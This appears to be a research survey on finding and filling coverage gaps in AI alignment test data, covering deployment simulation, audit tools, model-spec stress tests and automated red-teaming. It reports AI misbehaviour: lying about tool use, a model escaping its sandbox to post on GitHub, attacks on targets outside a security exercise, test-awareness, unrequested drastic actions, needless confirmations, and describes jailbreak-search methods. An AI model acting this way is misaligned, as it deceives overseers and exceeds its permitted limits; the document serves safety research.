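Every count in this kind of analysis depends on how someone sorts situations into types. Pal and colleagues sorted a public set of 1,533 sensor windows into 14 types by activity, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they also added intensity. The blind-spot mass rose with each addition, though the data had not changed. The match at 0.949 therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided each dataset.

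The same 1,000 scenarios could give any of these Good–Turing estimates:

| How the developer sorts them | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By the principle at stake | 0 | 0% |
| By the temptation and the occupation | 40 | 4% |
| By exact wording | 1,000 | 100% |

Sorting answers automatically still requires a choice about which ones count as the same. For open-ended answers, Li and colleagues treated two texts as the same if their embeddings were close enough. When they changed the cutoff, the answers seen so far stayed at 20 to 25% of the estimated total for six of their nine models. This suggests that the cutoff mattered little to this estimate, but the embedding still determined which texts counted as close. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding trained to capture writing style, their scores could no longer measure diversity of topic.

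The alternative is to list the types in advance. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic tests of AI agents, includes a score for users who know their subject well enough to do this. They choose attributes, such as the city and the kind of attraction in a travel request, and the score measures how evenly the data cover the combinations. For users without that knowledge, *SynAE* offers the Vendi score but acknowledges that it is then unclear whether a dataset covers the possible cases.

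Counting how many listed topics a dataset covers can give a very different result from measuring distances between its embeddings. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) compared real datasets with data from its own generator, Simula. The real data were sometimes more diverse than Simula's and sometimes less when measured by embeddings, but they almost always covered less of a taxonomy, a branching list of topics. Assuming its taxonomies are complete, the paper concludes that real data miss large parts of a subject.

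For alignment data, a list's level of detail matters as much as its completeness. The entry "honesty at work" would group the bookkeeping agent with hundreds of scenarios about faked expenses, so the count would show no gap. A more specific entry would reveal the gap, but only if someone thought to include it.

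## Finding gaps with real use and with other models

Users bring up situations that neither the developers nor the generating model listed. Records of their conversations can therefore show what a generated dataset leaves out and how often each kind of situation occurs. Other companies' models also help to find gaps, because they may do well on cases that the developer's own training missed.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

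In June 2026 OpenAI published a way of using such records before a release, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
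3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones and fix the instructions for a judge model. The share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Replaying real users' messages to a new model means nobody has to invent situations. Because the new model writes its own replies, the replay can also reveal misbehaviour that no earlier model showed.

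Williams and colleagues tried this on four models of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool.

For nine of the content categories, they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism. It found no unsafe answers on that topic from any model, so it predicted no change, while the real rate rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. The simulation's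 lead is much narrower when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 predictions correct (74%) against 16 of 27 (59%) for the difficult prompts.

The audit's main success was detecting "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and they found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. However, they ran that audit afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the method would find something rarer.

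### Where the forecasts failed

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
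|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table is impressive because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The last forecast was for a fall, but the rate rose, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

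Across all 20 categories, there was no evidence that the simulation did better than that assumption (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. The original forecasts, filed before the release, did no better.

The simulation beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which group a category will fall into, which limits how helpful this is. Still, it suggests that a large predicted change deserves investigation.

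Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find the source of the errors. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between these similar models.

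### Coverage as a matter of sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real conversations largely reduces coverage to two problems. The sample has to be large enough to include a misbehaviour, and the audit has to recognise it. If the misbehaviour occurs at rate r, the developer replays N conversations, and s is the chance that the audit notices it once it has occurred, then

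chance of finding it = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × s

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

More computing power can increase N, but not s. When the audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, they would expect about 20 cases and would almost certainly have at least 10. But they assumed that the audit never misses anything that occurs 10 times or more, and they could test this only on calculator hacking.

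A replay can include a situation and still miss the failure, as in the case of the bookkeeping agent. If users bring up the case once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 conversations will contain it about 20 times. But if the model mishandles the case once in 1,000 attempts, the expected number of failures in the replay is only 0.02.

A developer looking for coverage gaps could also compare users' messages with the training scenarios, regardless of how the model replied. Williams and colleagues did not do this. The comparison could show, before any model fails at the bookkeeping case, that the training data contain nothing like it. The conversations would also provide the real frequencies needed to estimate the blind-spot mass.

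### Uses that old conversations don't contain

Old conversations also have gaps. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It also left out requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models. A charity's bookkeeping agent would probably run through a business account or such software, so the main experiment would have missed it. People may also prefer a temporary chat for the kind of confidential problem that tests a model's principles.

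People will also use a more capable model for new kinds of tasks. Few people give a week's work to a model that loses track after an hour, so the current model's records contain few week-long tasks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a jump of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the task instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier,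 so conversations with them would contain few examples of what a model does after an hour of trying. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents.

Agents are also harder to replay, because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model comparing a simulated run with the real one picked the simulated run as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

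OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of this method, on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% when a mix of models did the original work. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the suspicion the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

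### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private use.

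In the study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from old WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat conversations predate GPT-5.1 by more than a year, but they still brought out its calculator hacking at about the real rate, so old situations can reveal a new failure.

The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents' work than for the rest. This is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. An auditor who relied on WildChat would have much the same gap that Anthropic found behind the blackmail, with plenty of chat and hardly any work with tools.

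### How real and generated prompts differ

Generated prompts can mislead a developer even when they cover the right subjects. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The system can look up a user's words directly, or first have a language model write an imaginary answer and then search for articles that resemble it. The second method took 96 seconds on average, including the time to write the final response, compared with 37 for the best direct search.

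Hussain and Nielbo had a model generate queries from the encyclopedia's articles and compared them with 1,000 real ones. They report that over 90% of the generated queries appeared to need the language model's help, while only 27.8% of the real ones needed it. Real users typed short phrases such as "human anatomy", which a direct search can match to an article. The generated queries were longer and used a wider vocabulary, so they shared fewer words with the articles.

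The two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing, though. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which direct search found no source. For generated queries rewritten as keywords, the study's other figures imply that this share was roughly 40%, not 90%. A fairer comparison is how much more often the slow method found a source than direct search did, which was 33 percentage points for the generated keywords and 14 for real queries. The generated queries still exaggerated the slow method's benefit, by a factor of about two.

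But real prompts aren't always more varied. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list each user's traits and preferences from past conversations. They then scored groups of users by how much their members differed on average.

| Source of users | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| WildChat, plain sample | 0.656 |
| Three recent synthetic datasets | 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706 |
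| WildChat, 5,000 users selected for diversity | 0.737 |

The plain sample of real people was less diverse than two of the three synthetic sets, partly because many WildChat users only asked about code. The selected group scored highest, but the researchers had chosen it for its diversity, so the result mainly shows that a large real dataset contains enough unusual people to form a diverse group. The score is also an average distance, which gives little information about rare types.

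Real conversations were nevertheless harder for models to interpret. Human annotators accepted fewer of the traits that a model inferred from them, often because the model had overgeneralised. For example, it decided that someone was learning French after a single request for a translation. So a sample of real use may contain difficulties that generated data lack, even if it is no more varied. A small random sample will mostly contain common situations, so a developer would have to search the records to find rare ones.

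### Where models disagree

If several models respond very differently to the same situation, their training or the principles behind it may not make clear what they should do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea to look for weak points in model specs. They tested 12 models (five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI) on more than 300,000 conflicts between values.

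The scenarios were based partly on 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that an earlier study had found Claude expressing in real conversations. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models, two versions of Claude and OpenAI's o3, write a request that set the two against each other. They also included versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

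Random pairing is a good way around a generator's habits, because it forces the model to combine values it might never have put together. But the study tried fewer than 3% of the about 5.5 million possible pairs. The list also contains only values Claude had already expressed, and the models still chose the setting and the details. The models refused many requests to write about dangerous subjects, which left real biological and chemical risks underrepresented.

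A judge model scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement about a scenario is

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

Suppose five models respond to the bookkeeping case, and their scores for favouring confidentiality are 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The standard deviation is about 1.8, above the study's threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 give 0.4.

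Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check the five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's spec, and used the majority verdict. The table counts a response as a violation if the judges found that it broke the spec or that its compliance was unclear.

| Scenarios | No model in violation | All five in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
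| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Cases where all five OpenAI models violated the spec were nearly five times as common where the models disagreed as in the random sample. In a finer breakdown by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest, about 13 times as much. One would expect at least one of five very different responses to be acceptable, so if none is, the spec may contradict itself or be unclear. In some cases, refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering broke a rule about safety.

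But the judges were not very reliable. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77% of responses. If one judge's objection is enough, the rate at the highest level of disagreement rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Disagreement between models also isn't always a fault. In 17.9% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, every response complied with the spec, perhaps because the spec leaves room for several good answers.

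Agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the disagreement score can't detect a mistake that every model makes. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the spec's rule about presenting any point of view. This limitation is serious because models tend to share errors and produce similar ideas even when different companies trained them. If no company's training data include an agent that discovers fraud, every model may fall back on the same default behavior, and D will be close to zero.

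Such cases could make up a large share of the total. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 scenarios are at the highest level of disagreement and the rest are at the lowest. At the study's rates, the first group would contain 97 violations by all five models and the second would contain 63. A developer who examined only the first group would miss about 40% of these violations.

### Audits that start from a written seed

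Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool that other organisations also use, uses one model to test another. As Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, an audit begins with a seed, a written instruction that sets out what to test. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the responses of any tools that the tested model tries to use. After the conversation, which lasted up to 30 turns in their experiments, a judge model scores it for misbehaviour.

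The seed supplies a situation that the auditor might not think of, such as the charity's bookkeeping agent. The auditor can then vary the details and adapt to what the tested model does. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and users can write their own.

Seeds can also come from real incidents. After several models had attacked real open-source software projects, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulation of the same circumstances with a version of Petri. It put GPT-6 Astra into a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. As the GPT-6 Astra system card reports, the model went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. (It often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it might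 act differently in a real one.)

The auditor doesn't always stick to its seed. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by having the auditor draft several versions of each move, revise them after criticism from a copy of the tested model, and keep the most realistic one. The share of comparisons in which the tested model rated the audit as more realistic than a real conversation rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. The audits also drifted from their seeds, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the seed's purpose into account only about 9% of the time.

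The drift changed which failures appeared. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's misbehaviour was mostly drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents that proved wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, so this behaviour disappeared. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. Pressure for realism can therefore make an audit miss rare situations, even ones that could really happen, while revealing failures in ordinary ones.

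A model's overall score may also be a poor measure of its behaviour in rare situations. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This is surprising, because Petri's seeds test for serious misconduct such as deception and resisting oversight, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Everyday behaviour may be a good guide to behaviour under pressure. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, common faults such as making things up may dominate both scores. If so, a model could improve its Petri score without getting any better at the rare situations the seeds describe, and a developer would notice this only by checking the results for each seed.

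## Filling the gaps

A developer who knows what is missing can usually add it easily by naming it in a prompt. Situations that nobody has thought to ask for are harder to add. Asking the generator for several scenarios at once, as in verbalized sampling, recovers some of the variety it can already produce but can't add much to it. To get more variety, a developer can combine features in a grid, run a search that rewards variety, start from outside material such as documents, or get people to help.

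### Crossing features in a grid

Companies that build self-driving cars have a similar problem. A car can drive well for months and still fail in a combination of conditions it rarely meets, such as a cyclist on a roundabout in heavy snow. Some of these companies use coverage-driven verification, a method that engineers also apply to electronics and other complex systems. They list the dimensions along which drives can differ, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and give each a set of values. A program picks combinations of values and fills in the other details at random. The engineers check how often the tests have covered each combination and how often the car failed in it. They aim the next tests at combinations with few tests or many failures, and add a dimension when a failure reveals one they had overlooked.

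A 2026 proposal would do the same for alignment training, with dimensions such as the kind of temptation, the model's role, the severity of the possible harm and the principle at stake. In its example table, an AI chief executive tempted by profit has had only 23% of the intended tests and fails 0.5% of them, while an AI researcher tempted by reputation has had 95% and fails 5.2%. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a low failure rate means little if the developer has run few tests. The proposal is based on analogy and includes no experiment. By the proposal's own account, the method suits accidents better than attacks, because an adversary looks for the worst case, which an average failure rate doesn't measure.

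Six dimensions of ten values each give a million full combinations, which is too many to write and check. There are only 1,500 pairs of values to cover, because six dimensions form 15 pairs and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of values. Each scenario has a value on all six dimensions, so it covers 15 of the 1,500. The table shows what to expect if a program draws 1,000 scenarios at random, with every value equally likely.

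| Combinations of | How many exist | Chance that 1,000 scenarios miss a particular one |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1,500 | 0.004% |
| Three values | 20,000 | 37% |
| All six values | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The chance that all 1,500 pairs appear is about 94%. Covering pairs can therefore expose a problem that two features cause together, but it will miss many that depend on three.

Suppose one dimension is the agent's job and another is the kind of wrongdoing. If one of the jobs is bookkeeping for a charity and one of the kinds of wrongdoing is secret payments to a relative, about 10 of the 1,000 scenarios would combine the two. An open request for a dilemma might produce that combination once in a million samples. This method produces it more often because a program chooses the combination and the generator fills in only the details. The generator can still fail to follow an instruction,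 and a filter can still discard a scenario because it seems odd.

### A grid for training a safety classifier

Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, tried a grid of this kind on a safety classifier, a small model that blocks harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot. The rows are topics such as fraud and privacy, each with a written policy, and the columns are ways of asking. For each rule, a generator writes pairs of similar-looking prompts, only one of which breaks it. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the address of the Norwegian parliament and the second asks for a coworker's home address.

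To decide where to add data, Zhang tests the classifier at several checkpoints during training, on prompts it has not trained on. If r is the pass rate in one cell at a checkpoint and r̄ is the average pass rate over all cells, the cell's score is

s = 1 − Σ (r − r̄)² / Σ (1 − r̄)²

where both sums run over the checkpoints. Suppose the average rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then 0.98, while one cell stays at 0.80. The top sum is 0.0649 and the bottom sum is 0.0129, so the cell scores about −4. A cell that follows the average exactly scores 1. In the experiment, one privacy cell scored −11.9, and the next worst scored −0.33.

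The score identifies cells that have fallen behind, but it measures mastery poorly. Zhang treats a score near 1 as a sign that a cell needs no more data. But under the formula, a cell with a perfect pass rate throughout scores 0, lower than a mediocre cell that matches the average.

Adding 187 untargeted examples to the privacy topic did not change the classifier's accuracy on it. Zhang then generated examples of the kinds of prompt the classifier got wrong, such as questions about fictional characters' personal details, and accuracy rose from 0.733 to 0.80. This gain of one correct answer in every 15 is only modest evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

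The finished classifier did much better on the main scoreboard, a test called XSTest, but worse in ways the scoreboard barely registered:

| Test | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised attacks | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| ToxicChat, real users' prompts | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

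On XSTest, the classifier missed only one more harmful prompt out of 200. On the other tests, the share of harmful prompts it missed rose by 2.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Zhang concludes that the training mostly made the classifier more lenient, without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Filling one gap can open another, and a developer who tests only the area that improved won't notice. Zhang's procedure checks for this before adding a new topic. It rejected a topic on sexual content because the classifier learned the topic but got worse elsewhere. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, fell from 0.944 to 0.916 over the whole grid.

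### Searching for the worst failure in every cell

A grid can also guide a search for failures. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from evolutionary computing to fill an archive of 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten categories of risk, such as fraud, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each cell holds the prompt that has so far drawn the most harmful answer from the model under test.

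At each step, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favoring cells with weak entries. A model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell. The tested model answers, and a judge model compares the answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer. A trick that works for one kind of crime can therefore become the starting point for a prompt about another. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell in advance partly because the rewriting model "could otherwise neglect entire categories", the same weakness that leaves gaps in generated scenarios.

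After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the archived prompts got an unsafe answer from a small Llama 2 model. A full archive did not guarantee varied prompts, though. The method normally discards a rewritten prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts nearly doubled, because one successful prompt could fill many cells with only small changes.

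The researchers then trained the model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. The success rate on 300 prompts from other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. The test prompts came from the same kind of search against the old model, so they missed most of the weaknesses that remained. A developer of alignment data should likewise search again after training, rather than rely only on scenarios held back from the original set.

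Later methods also reward success and variety together. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes versions that rank prompts by their effectiveness or keep a memory of earlier ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) set minimum levels of variety and coverage in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and found that these minimums stopped the search from settling on a few templates or neglecting whole categories. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) applies the idea to models that interpret images. Its search covered 126 skills, but the paper reports a trade-off between finding failures, keeping them varied and keeping the questions valid.

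The share of repaired cells in an archive limits the average severity of failures but not the maximum, so a nearly full archive can still leave a severe failure unrepaired. Shihab and Afrin (2026) show this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* with an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a failure of known severity. They counted a cell as repaired once the search had reached it. With 55% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was 95% as severe as the worst one at the start. That figure was still 95% with 82% of the cells repaired, and it was 62% with 96% repaired.

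A guarantee about the maximum requires a way to measure the distance between situations. Suppose every possible failure lies within distance r of a tested case, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no tested case is worse than ε after the repair. Then

worst remaining failure ≤ ε + L × r

Shihab and Afrin put rough values into this formula for a real model that scores the steps of maths solutions, using a grid of 25 cells. Testing 5 cells and testing 20 gave the same limit, 0.48, because in both cases some untested cell was one step away from a tested one. Only testing all 25 lowered the limit to 0.02. Ethical dilemmas have no agreed measure of distance, so a developer can't yet calculate such a limit for them.

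On that small grid, picking cases at random or trying every cell worked at least as well as the archive method for finding failures and supplying training examples. The archive was mainly useful as a record of where the failures were. A guided search is probably more useful when the grid is too large to fill.

### Starting from documents and real requests

Documents contain situations that neither the generator nor the developer would think of. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses web pages to build a set of a million requests. The researchers first filtered 1.92 million conversations from public datasets down to about 29,000 demanding requests. They found a related web page for each one, and a model described who might have made the request and why. Using these as examples, a smaller model then read new web pages, invented a user with a reason to care about each page's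 subject, and wrote that user's request. For an article on thyroid cancer, it invented a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic test.

In samples of 10,000 requests, this set had the highest Vendi score of the synthetic datasets compared. A small Llama model trained on it scored 18.9% on one benchmark of general helpfulness and 15.4% on another. The same model trained on a different set ten times as large scored 18.5% and 16.6%.

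A similar procedure could produce the bookkeeping case. A regulator's report on a charity that paid the founder's relatives would describe the fraud, so the generator wouldn't have to invent it. The report probably wouldn't mention an AI agent, but a program could add one by picking its role from a grid.

Filtering can undo some of this benefit. Zhu, Xu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring requests in each topic, using criteria that favour specific and technical problems. They also found possible safety risks in 4.3% of the requests, mostly requests for specialised advice, and planned to remove harmful content before publishing the set. That is sensible for a general dataset, but a developer of alignment data would want to keep many of those requests and pair them with good answers.

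More variety isn't always better. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models write short stories and questions about long texts, making seven versions of each dataset that ranged from least to most varied. Greater variety generally helped models trained on the data to predict real examples, but they never did as well as models trained on real data, which had an advantage because the test examples came from the same collections. The most varied stories also differed most from real ones, and the researchers conclude that variety can do harm when it takes the data too far from the real distribution. This is a reason to also use real conversations as seeds. The records that developers replay in deployment simulation could also give a generator examples of what users actually ask.

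### Mixing data from several models

Using several models seems an obvious remedy for gaps caused by one model's habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested part of this idea. They had models write new answers to about 15,000 questions that already had human answers. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from a single Llama model, from four models, or from people.

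Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict, so a drop in it can indicate that a model's output has narrowed. Measured with the original 8B model, average perplexity was 1.30 for that model's own answers, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on answers from four models, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Mixing sources therefore prevented the narrowing, although human answers raised perplexity much more.

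But every version used the same questions, so this experiment tested variety in answers, not in situations. *Artificial Hivemind* found overlap between models, so four generators could still leave out the same dilemmas as one.

Mixing sources also had a safety drawback. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and Schaffelder and Gatt looked for answers that were both harmful and high in quality, since these are the most dangerous. Among datasets written by small models, single-source ones carried more risk than mixed ones. But when the researchers trained the 70B model on mixed data, the risk grew with the size of the models that wrote it. They suggest that each large model has its own safeguards, and that mixing their answers sends conflicting signals. This explanation is untested, and the source models also differed in style.

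A developer might avoid the problem by having several models propose scenarios and one well-tested model write all the answers. This would vary the situations while keeping the lessons consistent.

### What people add

The same experiment gives some of the clearest evidence of how human data differ. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording, the human answers scored 89.15 and the models' 79.60. Vocabulary also grew faster in the human answers as the dataset got larger. The gap was much smaller for meaning, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95. The human answers were about a third as long, which may account for some of the difference in wording.

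Human data also made models fairer judges. Before the extra training, the 8B model's average preference score was 0.258 higher for its own news summaries than for those from other sources. Training on answers from four models reduced the gap to 0.159, and training on human answers removed it, though a gap of 0.060 remained in the 70B model. If a judge's bias toward its own style extends to scenarios, human data could improve the filtering even if people write no new ones. But training on human answers also weakened refusals, although the resulting harmful answers were often poor.

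People can also supply material for models to recombine. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, note that models that learn by trial and error to attack other models tend to find a narrow range of successful attacks. Their search therefore draws on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that other researchers collected from the internet. One request and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways, so the search learns which combinations are worth trying.

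Domain experts can catch errors that automatic checks miss. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their search to cybersecurity, an automatic classifier rated every archived prompt as malicious. Human experts agreed on only 80 to 94% of them, depending on the model tested.

An expert's time may be better spent listing kinds of situation than writing whole scenarios. An accountant who audits charities, for example, could spend an hour listing the ways money goes missing. In the grid with six dimensions of ten values, each new value creates 50 new pairs, ten with each of the other five dimensions, and a generator can write scenarios for them. No published experiment appears to have compared which kinds of situation experts and models leave out, so the case for experts rests on their knowledge of rare events.

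### Automated researchers and known failures

Models can also design the remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures. These included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and data, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

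The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so it counts as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these values across benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing did well in nearly all the Petri audits. In a separate test, optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, so varied tests seem to matter even when the failure is well known.

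For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from lucky scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

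The agents tended to repeat themselves. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. This repetition did little harm here, since one good approach is enough to fix a known failure, but it would do much more harm in a search for failures that nobody has described.

A small amount of well-targeted data can also achieve a lot. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version.

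*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's account of the study on Anthropic's site, reports that the chosen methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance.

The study used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, to leave room for improvement. A model that mishandles a situation once in 1,000 attempts would score 0.999 on a benchmark that counts good responses, so the study would have excluded such a rare failure.

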